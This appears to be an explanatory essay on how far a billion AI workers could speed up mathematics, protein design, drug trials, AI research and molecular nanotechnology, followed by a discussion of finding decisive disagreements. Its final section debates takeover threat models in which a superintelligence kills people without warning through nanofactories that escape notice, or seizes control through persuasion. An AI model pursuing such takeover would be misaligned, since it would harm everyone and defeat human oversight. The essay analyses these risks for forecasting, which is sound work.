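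Even in mathematics, however, a modest amount of thought did not solve most problems. In October OpenAI announced solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that a solution took, on average, as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. The remaining nine-tenths might need more hours or more able AIs, and OpenAI has not disclosed which problems these were.

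People have to read the results, which is a slow step here too. Only 127 of the solved problems came with code that guarantees their logic, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Mathematicians will probably take years to work out exactly what the breakthroughs are. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had already warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without adding to anyone's understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. A large AI workforce can do nearly all of the work of producing a correct proof, but human reading speed limits how much it can help people understand the proof.

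Theoretical physics lies between the tasks that yield to thought and those that must wait for experiments. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even if the attempt had produced several good theories, physicists would still have needed experiments to choose between them.

The difference between mathematics and other fields may come from the AIs' skills as well as from the need for experiments. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to prove theorems does not carry over far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI might solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems whose answers a computer checks at once, but most other fields have no such supply of quick, reliable answers. A field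 with slow experiments may therefore lag both because the AIs have to wait for results and because they are less skilled in it. The billion-AI thought experiment assumes that the AIs are as good as skilled professionals at everything, which leaves waiting as the only reason for a lag.

### Protein design

In protein design, thinking produces a candidate and a laboratory test shows whether it works. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, which determine what the proteins do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which researchers usually use specialised biology models.

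In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. It wrote code that generated the small proteins' shapes. A specialised model then proposed amino-acid sequences to produce those shapes, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 attached to the target IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

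Even an 11 per cent success rate is useful, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 10.9 per cent chance of working, 26 designs give about a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. At a 50 per cent success rate, five designs would be enough. A laboratory with the better designer would run 21 fewer tests, but it would still have to wait for one round of results. Greater skill saves much more time when no design in the first round would otherwise work, as might happen with a target like TrkA.

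OpenAI's models did better when they started from something that already worked. When researchers asked for new sequences for small proteins already known to attach to a target, 75 of 88 designs succeeded for one target, 26 of 42 for a second and 8 of 59 for a third. When the models redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, 128 of 182 versions still attached. For three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 attached. The tasks and targets differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they fit the view that success depends largely on existing data.

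UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models may partly be reproducing their training data. OpenAI has one result that makes simple copying less likely. For a single new shape, its model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. The model could still have learned patterns that hold only for proteins like those in its data.

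The general-purpose model also did not surpass the specialised ones at everything. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher success rates in the laboratory, although these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and what they count as attachment. OpenAI's models were still clearly weak at predicting a protein's complete structure. A protein that attaches to its target is also only a candidate for a medicine, and researchers still have to find out whether it is safe and helps patients.

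### Drug trials

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long that can take. The disease scars the lungs, and patients typically survive three to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks, which nobody had previously linked to such scarring, and to design its molecule.

An earlier 12-week trial of 71 patients measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. These results were promising, but the trial was small and short.

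In September 2026 the company began a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. The trial's leading investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if conditions are favourable.

Amdahl's law limits how much a billion AIs could shorten this schedule. Suppose approval would take three and a half years. The AIs could help find patients, analyse the results and prepare the application, but each patient's treatment would still last a year. Even if everything else took no time, the process would go at most three and a half times faster. In practice the gain would be smaller, because patients have to agree to take part and regulators have to be satisfied.

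AI can speed up the work before human trials much more than the trials themselves. Insilico Medicine selected nine new drug candidates for development in the first eight months of 2026, a record for the company. If AI did this across the industry, far more drugs would be waiting for trials. The drugs might also be better. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so AIs that chose candidates well could greatly increase the number of new medicines each year without shortening any trial. We can therefore forecast a much bigger change in how many medicines superintelligence would produce in twenty years than in how soon the first would arrive.

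### Can AI shorten the slow steps?

Simulations can save time by replacing experiments. This works well where scientists know the governing rules and have enough computing power, as when engineers test a bridge design on a computer. Whether it works for nanoscale machines is an important question about molecular nanotechnology. In biology, present methods are useful but unreliable. Specialised models helped select the 322 proteins that Onava tested, and 287 of those failed to attach. Better models would catch more of these failures in advance, but developers need laboratory results to train and check the models.

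Running more experiments at once also saves time, sometimes at great expense. In the rentosertib trial, suppose the difference between treated and untreated patients grows steadily over the year. After 12 weeks it would be 12/52 of its final size, or about 23 per cent. The random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so to detect the smaller difference equally well, the trial would need about 19 times as many patients, or (52/12)². That is roughly 6,000 people instead of 320, spread over nearly 900 centres if the number per centre stayed the same. The company would save 40 weeks but learn nothing about side effects that appear after six months.

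Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the one before. If a chemist needs ten rounds of tests and each takes a week, a thousand laboratories can't finish sooner by dividing the rounds among themselves, but they can try many possible next steps at once. Suppose every round ends with a choice among ten options. A thousand laboratories could test all the combinations of three successive choices together, since 10³ is 1,000, and so do three rounds in the time of one. Covering six rounds this way would take a million laboratories. If the AIs had good enough judgement to narrow each choice to two plausible options, 64 laboratories could cover six rounds.

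Automated laboratories let machines carry out the experiments that AIs plan. A robot can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person who works 40, but working longer hours does not shorten an eight-hour reaction. The best-known test is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes and heats powders to make new materials. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists who examined the results concluded that it had not made any new materials, and they blamed much of the error on the automatic interpretation of X-ray measurements. A faster laboratory is of little use if its measurements are unreliable. The original study also did not compare the A-Lab with a team of chemists given the same equipment, so it does not show how much automation speeds up research.

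Amodei puts more hope in new research tools. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year. These discoveries are often new ways to measure or alter living things, such as reading genomes or editing genes with CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few scientists tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

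The CRISPR example is good evidence that biologists sometimes lack an idea rather than an experiment. It is weaker evidence about how often more researchers would have found the idea, because the one curiosity that turned out to matter is easy to pick out in hindsight. During those 25 years, scientists also used experiments to learn a good deal about how CRISPR works in bacteria. Still, if Amodei is even partly right, AIs could also shorten the slow experimental steps. A method for testing a treatment on cells instead of live animals, for example, might cut the wait from months to days.

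Such gains multiply. If better planning halves the number of experiments in a sequence and better tools halve the time each one takes, the sequence takes a quarter of the time. For a project with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, this raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 40 times.

### Computing power in AI research

AIs may speed up AI research less than mathematics, even though experiments in AI need no cells or chemicals. To test an idea for a better AI, researchers usually have to train a model, which takes chips and time. A company with a hundred times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips would have a hundredth as much computing power per researcher.

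Some forecasters therefore expect the extra researchers to spend most of their time waiting for chips. Others answer that the researchers could get more out of the chips by testing ideas on smaller models, finding mistakes before a run starts and stopping failed runs early. The dispute is about how far thinking can replace computing power. Suppose that progress at present depends equally on both. If thinking is a poor substitute for computing power, Amdahl's law with *p* at 0.5 is a reasonable model, and a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about twice as fast. If thinking is a fairly good substitute, progress might be proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the computing power. A hundred times as many researchers would then make progress ten times as fast, and adding more would keep helping.

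Past experience does little to settle which formula is right, because researchers and computing power have mostly grown together, and when both grow a hundredfold, both formulas give a hundredfold increase in progress. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows at what point such obstacles would start to slow the automation of AI research, and they recommend tracking this closely. Computing power won't stay fixed either, since their estimates of falling prices and rising investment imply that the stock of AI hardware grows almost fourfold a year. After one year of that growth, the more pessimistic formula gives the company with a hundred times as many researchers a speed-up of about seven times, up from two at the start.

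## Could such a workforce build molecular nanotechnology?

Researchers in molecular nanotechnology have to wait for experiments in which a microscope moves single atoms, much as AI researchers wait for training runs. Very few laboratories can do these experiments. A billion AIs could do plenty of thinking, so their progress would depend on how many such experiments the work needs and how far calculation can replace them.

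### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described factories with conveyor belts, gears and arms far smaller than a cell, which would build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen points. Researchers call this *mechanosynthesis*. A machine would control which molecules meet and where, whereas molecules in a flask collide at random and the chemist has to find conditions that make the right reaction the most likely. Most products that companies now sell as nanotechnology contain very small particles or thin coatings, such as the grains of zinc oxide in sunscreen. Manufacturers make these in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes.

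One such machine would be too slow to make anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a microscope that placed one atom a minute would need about 10^17 years to assemble it, several million times the age of the universe. Drexler therefore wanted factories that could build more factories. If the first weighed a billionth of a gram and every factory copied itself once a day, their total mass would reach a tonne in 50 days, because 2^50 is about 10^15.

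The goal therefore has three milestones of very different difficulty. Engineers must place single atoms reliably, then build a working part such as a gear, and then build a machine that makes more machines.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, doubted that anyone could get past the first. He debated Drexler in print in 2003. His "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it at once, and there is no room for that many manipulators. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off. He thought that only something very like an enzyme could control a reaction that precisely, and enzymes work in water, where many of the materials Drexler wanted cannot form.

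Drexler replied that his designs had no fingers. A tool would carry a reactive group already bonded to its end, and the tool's shape and restricted movement would determine which bonds formed and broke. The physicist Richard Jones published a sceptical article in 2008, and Freitas and Merkle answered in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of the problems he raised were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". At the time, neither side could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

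### Placing single atoms

In 1990 researchers at IBM used the needle of a microscope to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so sliding it across a surface is much easier than making and breaking the strong covalent bonds that would hold a machine together.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to do the harder job with diamond. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, expected to be assembling structures in parallel by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030. titotal (2023) investigated the project's progress in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, whose title refers to Yudkowsky's name for tiny self-copying machines that a hostile superintelligence might build. Every publication titotal could find from the collaboration was theoretical.

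One paper that titotal examined simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. The difficulty is getting the right joint to break. In the simulation, the carbon came away with the tool four times out of five with a germanium tool and every time with a silicon one. In a later simulation by the same programme, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

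The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months that had produced a few blurred images. Moriarty told titotal that on silicon, a damaged microscope tip is easy to repair by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and move it back. The group switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch, but never deposited any atoms. titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead".

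A private company was still working on molecular nanotechnology. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, an announcement on one researcher's website, mentions that Nanofactory Corporation was active in 2008 and that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Wang, one of its first investors, describes the firm as extremely secretive in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* and puts the Canadian government's contribution at $40 million. The company, now CBN Nano Technologies, began to publish its main experiments in December 2025, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors.

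Its method turns a scanning tunnelling microscope upside down. Such a microscope normally senses a surface through a tiny current that flows to a sharp metal needle, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the needle's end are arranged. CBN's researchers replaced the needle with a small silicon chip that is flat at its tip. On the surface opposite, they scattered tall molecules that each stand on three legs and hold up a pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine. Each molecule serves as both a needle and a chemical tool. To add carbon to the chip, the researchers take these steps:

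1. A pulse of voltage removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two silicon atoms ready to react.
2. A higher voltage knocks the iodine cap off one of the molecules.
3. With the voltage at zero, the microscope brings the chip towards the molecule, going 50 picometres closer at each attempt (less than half the length of the carbon pair), until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. The microscope pulls the chip away. If all goes well, the carbon pair breaks off from the tool and stays on the chip.
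5. A fresh molecule takes an image of the result.

All this happens in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

The first experiments only removed atoms. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reported removing single hydrogen atoms from the chip in 27 of 28 trials. Five months later, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reported placing carbon pairs at the intended spots in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X, and they attached a second pair to one already on the chip to make a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far.

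Their most elaborate structure was two of these chains side by side. It took four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so the chance of all four succeeding was about 70 per cent. Longer sequences need far more reliable transfers. The failure rate per transfer would have to be below one in a million to give an even chance of making a million transfers without an error.

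Engineers can relax that requirement if they can find and repair mistakes. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, did this once on a very small scale, when they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it. They also found that results depend heavily on the surface and the tool's design. The tool that had worked so well for their colleagues on hydrogen-coated silicon left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts on bare silicon, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, giving it shorter legs and replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, although its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. They made 100 of those attempts at 77 kelvin, which needs only liquid nitrogen.

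Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview on a cryonics site sympathetic to Drexler, concludes that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" have turned out to be design problems in these limited systems. That seems right, since a tool can carry a reactive group to a chosen place and release it more than 90% of the time. But Smalley also doubted that such tools could handle chemistry in general, and so far they can add only one kind of fragment and remove only two kinds of atom.

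AI has begun to do the microscope operator's work as well. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, it arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper, using about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. The system learned how hard and how fast to push from its own attempts, but a person still had to restore the microscope's tip from time to time. The molecules only rest on the copper and have no bonds to one another, so this is much easier than CBN's task.

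### Parts, and machines that make machines

Nobody has yet built a moving part by placing atoms one at a time. CBN's most intricate published structures involve fewer than twenty atoms, while Drexler's gear designs contain thousands.

Chemists have made moving parts in other ways. titotal's examples include molecular "cars" that have four round carbon molecules for wheels and a top speed of about 300 nanometres an hour. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, swings round and sets it down when researchers change the acidity of the solution. DNA is a particularly good building material because researchers can choose sequences that make its strands fold into boxes, spheres and flasks. One group used a folded DNA device to target tumours in mice.

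Parts like these form by the trillion in a single flask, so they avoid the slowness of the microscope. But they are soft, and the water around them constantly knocks them about. Drexler always expected his first machines to be engineered proteins, which would then help to build stiffer machines. AI has made such proteins much easier to design. About a tenth of GPT-6.2's designs stuck to their target, but that is far simpler than carrying out a programmed series of reactions. titotal doubts that protein machines would solve the chemical problems of the later stages. It is hard to see why a wobbling protein would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

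Living cells are the only molecular machines that make more of themselves, and they show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible. A bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes, using ribosomes that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Nobody knows whether engineers could make stiff self-copying machinery that works outside water and builds a wide range of products.

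titotal's verdict in 2023 was that molecular nanotechnology looked "20 years away from being '20 years away'". At the existing pace of research, titotal guessed, it would take at least 60 years, if it ever happened. The later experiments count somewhat against this. titotal had described setting down a single pair of carbon atoms as too hard, and CBN has now done it hundreds of times, though on silicon rather than diamond. But CBN and its predecessor took some seventeen years to get that far, and most of the difficulty lies in the other two milestones.

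### A billion years to think

Readers of titotal's article argued about whether AI could get there faster. One, who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, said that no amount of intelligence could produce it without years of laboratory work. Another replied with a thought experiment similar to the one about a billion AIs. In it, 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers are immortal, have perfect memories and get a billion years to think. They can use 10^30 computing operations in total, but can run only the experiments that an AI in a hurry could run, which means effectively no interesting ones. The commenter was uncertain but guessed that the team would have perhaps a 40 per cent chance of success, and added that a superintelligence would be like this team but more capable.

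The head of the nanotechnology company replied, "No, absolutely not." Suppose someone holds up some fingers behind their back, and the same 10,000 people have a billion years to decide on a single guess of how many. The extra time does not help, because they can never see the fingers.

The reply's next objection was that the team might not recognise success. To design nanomachines without experiments, they would have to choose among many candidate simulations of how molecules react. They could test each one against published results, but many of those are wrong. Some recipes for making molecules do not work as described, and some images come from a different run of the experiment. People who have never seen an experiment fail would not know which papers to distrust. If they used only some of the results, millions of different rules might each fit part of the literature, and the team could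 not tell which simulation was right.

The commenter who had guessed 40 per cent presumed instead that when physics allows something, it is very hard to show that enough intelligence could not achieve it. The commenter thought that the same team, given all the books of 1900 and a great deal of film of the world then, would have a good chance of designing nearly every modern invention so that it worked at the first attempt. The team would make everything much stronger than necessary, to allow for what they could not test. Aeroplanes seemed fairly easy to the commenter, and rockets feasible.

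The company's head called this hindsight. We know aeroplanes can be built because people have built them, but nobody has built a nanofactory. Even if one would work, there might be no way to get to it from present tools. Some very heavy atoms, for example, may be stable in theory, but physicists have no way to make them. The two ended the discussion without agreeing.

The comparison with hidden fingers is too strong. The guessers have no evidence about the number of fingers, but the behaviour of molecules follows from equations that physicists have known for about a century. Solving those equations exactly would take more computation than the team has. How much this limits the team depends on the accuracy of the approximations it can compute.

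### How far simulation can go

The computation needed to solve the equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore often use *density functional theory* (DFT), which works with the overall density of electrons instead of following how each one responds to all the others. Its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so a calculation with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long. For a more accurate standard method, computing time grows as the seventh power, so doubling the atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long.

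The company's head claimed that DFT "utterly ignores" exchange and correlation, and so leaves out the van der Waals forces on which nanomachines would depend. This is wrong as stated, because DFT includes a term for exchange and correlation, which are two ways in which electrons avoid one another. Exchange results from a rule of quantum mechanics, and correlation from the electrons' repulsion. Nobody knows the term's exact formula, so chemists use approximations. Many of the simpler ones miss an important part of the van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between molecules that have not bonded. Chemists have had corrections for this for years, and Cowie and colleagues used a version of DFT that includes one.

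The underlying worry is still reasonable, because even a corrected approximation is often wrong by about 0.1 electronvolts (eV), a unit chemists use for the energy of a single bond. In CBN's experiments, an error of that size could reverse a prediction. When the microscope pulls the chip away, either the germanium-carbon bond breaks and the carbon stays on the chip, or the silicon-carbon bond breaks and the carbon leaves with the tool. Using small stand-in molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 eV for the germanium bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon bond. By that calculation, the silicon bond is slightly weaker and should break first, but in the laboratory the germanium bond broke more than nine times in ten.

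A fuller simulation of the whole movement correctly predicted success. But a team without a microscope would have had only that simulation and a calculation that narrowly favoured failure, much like the earlier theorists, whose two simulations of a germanium tool on diamond disagreed.

Calculation worked better when the bond strengths differed by a wider margin. For the redesigned tool with carbon in place of germanium, Blue and colleagues calculated that the bond holding the carbon pair had a strength of 5.488 eV, about 0.3 eV more than the bond between silicon and carbon. They expected the tool to keep its carbon and pull silicon out, and it did so every time. People who could not experiment might therefore restrict themselves to reactions with wide margins, much as Drexler did in his exploratory engineering. This would rule out many useful reactions, and nobody knows whether the rest would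 be enough to build a whole machine.

The allowance of 10^30 operations is also useful, although the company's head objected that the largest supercomputer would need 30,000 years to perform that many. All the AI chips that existed in January 2026 could together perform them in roughly two years at the low precision that AI uses. Chemistry often needs higher precision, which would take longer. If the more accurate method needs 10^18 operations for 100 atoms, the team could do a trillion such calculations, or a single one on about 5,000 atoms. Placing an atom mainly involves the hundred or so atoms nearest to it, so they could study individual reactions thoroughly and use the results to check methods that need less computation. They could not check a complete machine this way, so they would have to rely on simplified models of its parts, as engineers do when they design a circuit without simulating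 every electron.

Even accurate simulations describe only the atoms that someone puts into them. Moriarty's group failed because diamond ruins microscope tips in a way that is slow to repair, not because a formula was wrong. Few theorists would have thought to include that damage in a simulation. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes a similar point about components. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly measured how each chip on it behaves. The components of nanomachines do not exist yet, so nobody has measured them.

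One reply to that essay warns that the same style of argument would have been wrong about protein folding. In 2008 people said that even a superintelligence could not predict the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold, an AI far short of superintelligence, has since done so for most of them. This is a fair warning against confident claims that something cannot be calculated. However, AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand known structures, whereas CBN's three papers report about 740 trials in total, nearly all with two tools on one material.

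A machine that must work at the first attempt is also especially hard to build. If a design rests on 1,000 untested assumptions and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the design has a 37 per cent chance of working, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance if each is 99 per cent likely. Designers can improve the odds with spare parts and several independent designs, but only against the kinds of failure they anticipate. A 40 per cent chance of success for the 10,000 scientists therefore looks too high. "Absolutely not" is too confident in the other direction, since nobody has shown that reactions with wide margins are too few.

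### Ten years with laboratories

The AIs in the billion-AI thought experiment could be allowed to run experiments. Over a billion years, 10,000 people would do 10^13 person-years of thinking. A billion AIs working at human speed for ten years would do 10^10, a thousandth as much. But if the AIs had laboratories, they could find out within days which of two simulations was right, and their first design would not have to work.

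In another discussion of titotal's article, one commenter asked whether a million superintelligences could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. The commenter split the question into stages, asking in effect whether a nanofactory is physically possible, whether anyone could ever build one starting from today's technology, and whether they could do it quickly.

The commenter thought it 80 per cent likely that a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is physically possible, while titotal put the chance at no more than 10 per cent. If any material could be used, the commenter gave a 95 per cent chance that something could outdo existing life, and titotal gave a chance above 95 per cent. But the commenter had in mind a programmable factory far more versatile than any organism, while titotal meant something more impressive than a bacterium, without knowing how much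 more.

The commenter and titotal were both nearly certain that a galaxy full of superintelligences could build such a machine within a million years, if it is possible at all. They disagreed about how quickly it could be done. The commenter guessed that the chance of some very powerful nanofactory was about 50 per cent, while titotal thought that a million superintelligences would probably fail. Both expected plenty of clever ideas, but titotal thought experiments would be in short supply, because people in laboratories work at a human pace and an automated laboratory would take years to build.

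A billion human-level AIs could greatly reduce that shortage if people gave them the equipment. With 1,000 microscopes like CBN's, each making 20 trials a day, they would collect about 7 million results a year, roughly ten thousand times as many as CBN has published. That should be enough to train good predictive models of these reactions and to show which simulations to trust. In two or three years, a well-funded programme could plausibly build the microscopes and train people or robots to run them. Tools that work at 77 kelvin would make the equipment cheaper to run.

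More microscopes do not help with steps that have to follow one another. When a tool fails, chemists have to work out why, design a new molecule, make it and test it. The time the whole project takes then depends mostly on how many such rounds it needs and how long each one lasts:

| Rounds in sequence | Two days each | Two weeks each | Two months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 months | 4 years | 17 years |
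| 300 | 1.6 years | 12 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 5.5 years | 38 years | 167 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Making a new molecular tool can take a chemist weeks or months, so human researchers are probably in the right-hand columns. AIs could shorten each round by preparing hundreds of candidate tools before anyone knew which would be useful, and they could reduce the number of rounds by learning more from each. A few hundred rounds of about a week each would fit into ten years, but a thousand rounds of two weeks each would take almost forty.

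The time needed would also depend on the size of the first self-copying machine. If it needed a billion atoms and each microscope could place a pair of carbon atoms every minute, 1,000 microscopes would take about a year. That rate is optimistic, since CBN's researchers stop to take an image after every small approach. Nobody has shown how to join parts from different microscopes, either. If the machine needed as many atoms as a bacterium, about 10^11, the same microscopes would take a century. In that case, the AIs would have to build simpler machines first and use those to make the rest, or begin with proteins and DNA, which cells and chemical synthesis already produce in enormous numbers.

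With ten years and ample laboratories, a billion AIs would very probably reach the first milestone, because CBN has come most of the way with a few dozen people. They also seem likely to build a working part. A microscope that can correct its own mistakes could assemble the few thousand atoms needed, and proteins offer another way to make the part. It is much less certain that they would build a machine that makes more machines, and either outcome is plausible. Without the laboratories, they would produce mostly designs.

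By the lower-bound argument, a superintelligence with the same laboratories could then probably build working parts within ten years. It might also reach the third milestone even if a billion human-level AIs failed to, since it might need only a hundred rounds of experiments where they needed a thousand. It would still have to wait for each molecule to form.

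## How does this reasoning show which disagreements are decisive?

When titotal and a reader both assumed a million superintelligences, they no longer had to argue about how clever AI might become, but they still disagreed about how quickly anyone could run the experiments. The billion-AI thought experiment likewise fixes the number and ability of the AIs, so people who still disagree must differ about the task, the surroundings or how much the task matters.

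### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, has taught a method for finding decisive disagreements called *double crux*. Two people start with a claim they disagree about. Each looks for a belief that, if false, would change their mind about the claim. They compare these beliefs until they find a question that they answer differently and whose answer could change either person's mind. They then investigate that question instead of the original claim. If it is too broad, they look for a narrower question that it depends on.

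A question can settle a disagreement only if both people's views depend on the answer. Suppose an engineer thinks superintelligence would replace most of the world's factories within ten years, but would give up the claim if each new factory took five years to build. An economist disagrees because she expects governments to forbid the factories, however fast they could be built. Construction time is then a crux only for the engineer, so the two could spend a year studying it and still disagree.

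### Measuring how much a question matters

A crux should change a forecast "substantially", and it is possible to put a number on that. Let *p* be a person's present forecast for some outcome and *q* the probability that a certain claim is true. The forecast will become *a* if the claim proves true and *b* if it proves false. The expected squared change in the forecast is then

*q*(*a* − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

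Suppose someone gives an outcome a 30 per cent chance. They would raise this to 60 per cent if a certain claim were true and lower it to 10 per cent if it were false, and they think the claim is 40 per cent likely. The expected squared change is

0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06.

The most informative answer would reveal the outcome itself. The forecast would go to 100 per cent with a probability of 0.3 and to zero with a probability of 0.7, so the expected squared change would be 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The claim's value of 0.06 is 29 per cent of this maximum.

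| Chance that the claim is true | Forecast if true | Forecast if false | Expected squared change | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 29% |
| 50% | 32% | 28% | 0.0004 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 29.4% | 0.0036 | 1.7% |

Settling the claim in the second row would be worth almost nothing to the forecaster, however heatedly people argue about it. The claim in the third row would triple the forecast if it were true, but it almost certainly isn't, so the forecaster will probably learn very little from investigating it.

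This measure is closely related to the Brier score. A person who gives a 30 per cent chance expects a Brier score of 0.42, which falls to an expected 0.30 once they know whether the first claim is true. The improvement of 0.12 is twice the expected squared change.

The present forecast must also equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Here, 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. Someone who says 30 per cent now, but 60 per cent if the claim is true and 25 per cent if it is false, has made a mistake, because with the same weights the two later forecasts average 39 per cent.

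Answering a question can close the gap between two people's forecasts if they disagree about the answer but agree on what it would imply. Suppose they agree that an outcome is 60 per cent likely if a claim is true and 10 per cent likely if it is false, but one thinks the claim is 90 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent. Their forecasts are 55 and 15 per cent, and learning whether the claim is true would remove the whole 40-point gap. If they instead agreed about the claim's probability and differed only in how they would respond to the answer, learning it might move both forecasts a lot in the same direction and leave them just as far apart.

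### Is nanotechnology a crux?

How much a question matters also depends on the outcome being forecast, which explains a long-running disagreement about nanotechnology. In a discussion of titotal's article, one reader argued that the story in which AI kills everyone without warning depends on nanotechnology. With self-copying nanofactories, a superintelligence could make its own computers without first building and maintaining worldwide supply chains, which people would notice. Another participant answered that Yudkowsky often says his case for the danger does not depend on nanotechnology. The opening post of *For FAI* similarly expresses doubt that nanotechnology is practical, but full conviction that an AI smarter than people could take control of the world by ordinary means such as persuasion and politics.

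Both sides can be right, because they are forecasting different outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence could develop self-copying nanotechnology quickly. The probability of a sudden catastrophe without warning might then be 40 per cent if it could and 2 per cent if it could not. The forecast without knowing which is true is 9.6 per cent, and finding out is worth 27 per cent of the maximum. A broader outcome is that people lose control to AI, whether suddenly or slowly. If the probability of that is 55 per cent with nanotechnology and 50 per cent without, finding out is worth only about 0.2 per cent of the maximum. Proof that such nanotechnology was impossible would therefore settle most of the argument about sudden catastrophe but almost none of the argument about losing control.

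A reader of *For FAI* gave another reason why nanotechnology might matter little. Nanotechnology was one of perhaps a dozen powerful technologies that an AI could invent or put to new use, so the chance that at least one would work was high. If each of twelve technologies has an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. Ruling out nanotechnology reduces this only to 91 per cent. But the chances are not independent if all twelve technologies need long series of experiments. Whether they need such experiments is then a much better crux than whether any single technology would work, because the answer would raise or lower all twelve chances at once.

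People may argue about nanotechnology at length without considering it a crux. The commenter who gave 10,000 immortal scientists a 40 per cent chance of designing nanomachines also thought the limits of a very powerful superintelligence were not very important, because weaker AIs would already have made people obsolete. Another participant advised anyone who did consider nanotechnology a crux to check that it was one before working on cleverer arguments about it.

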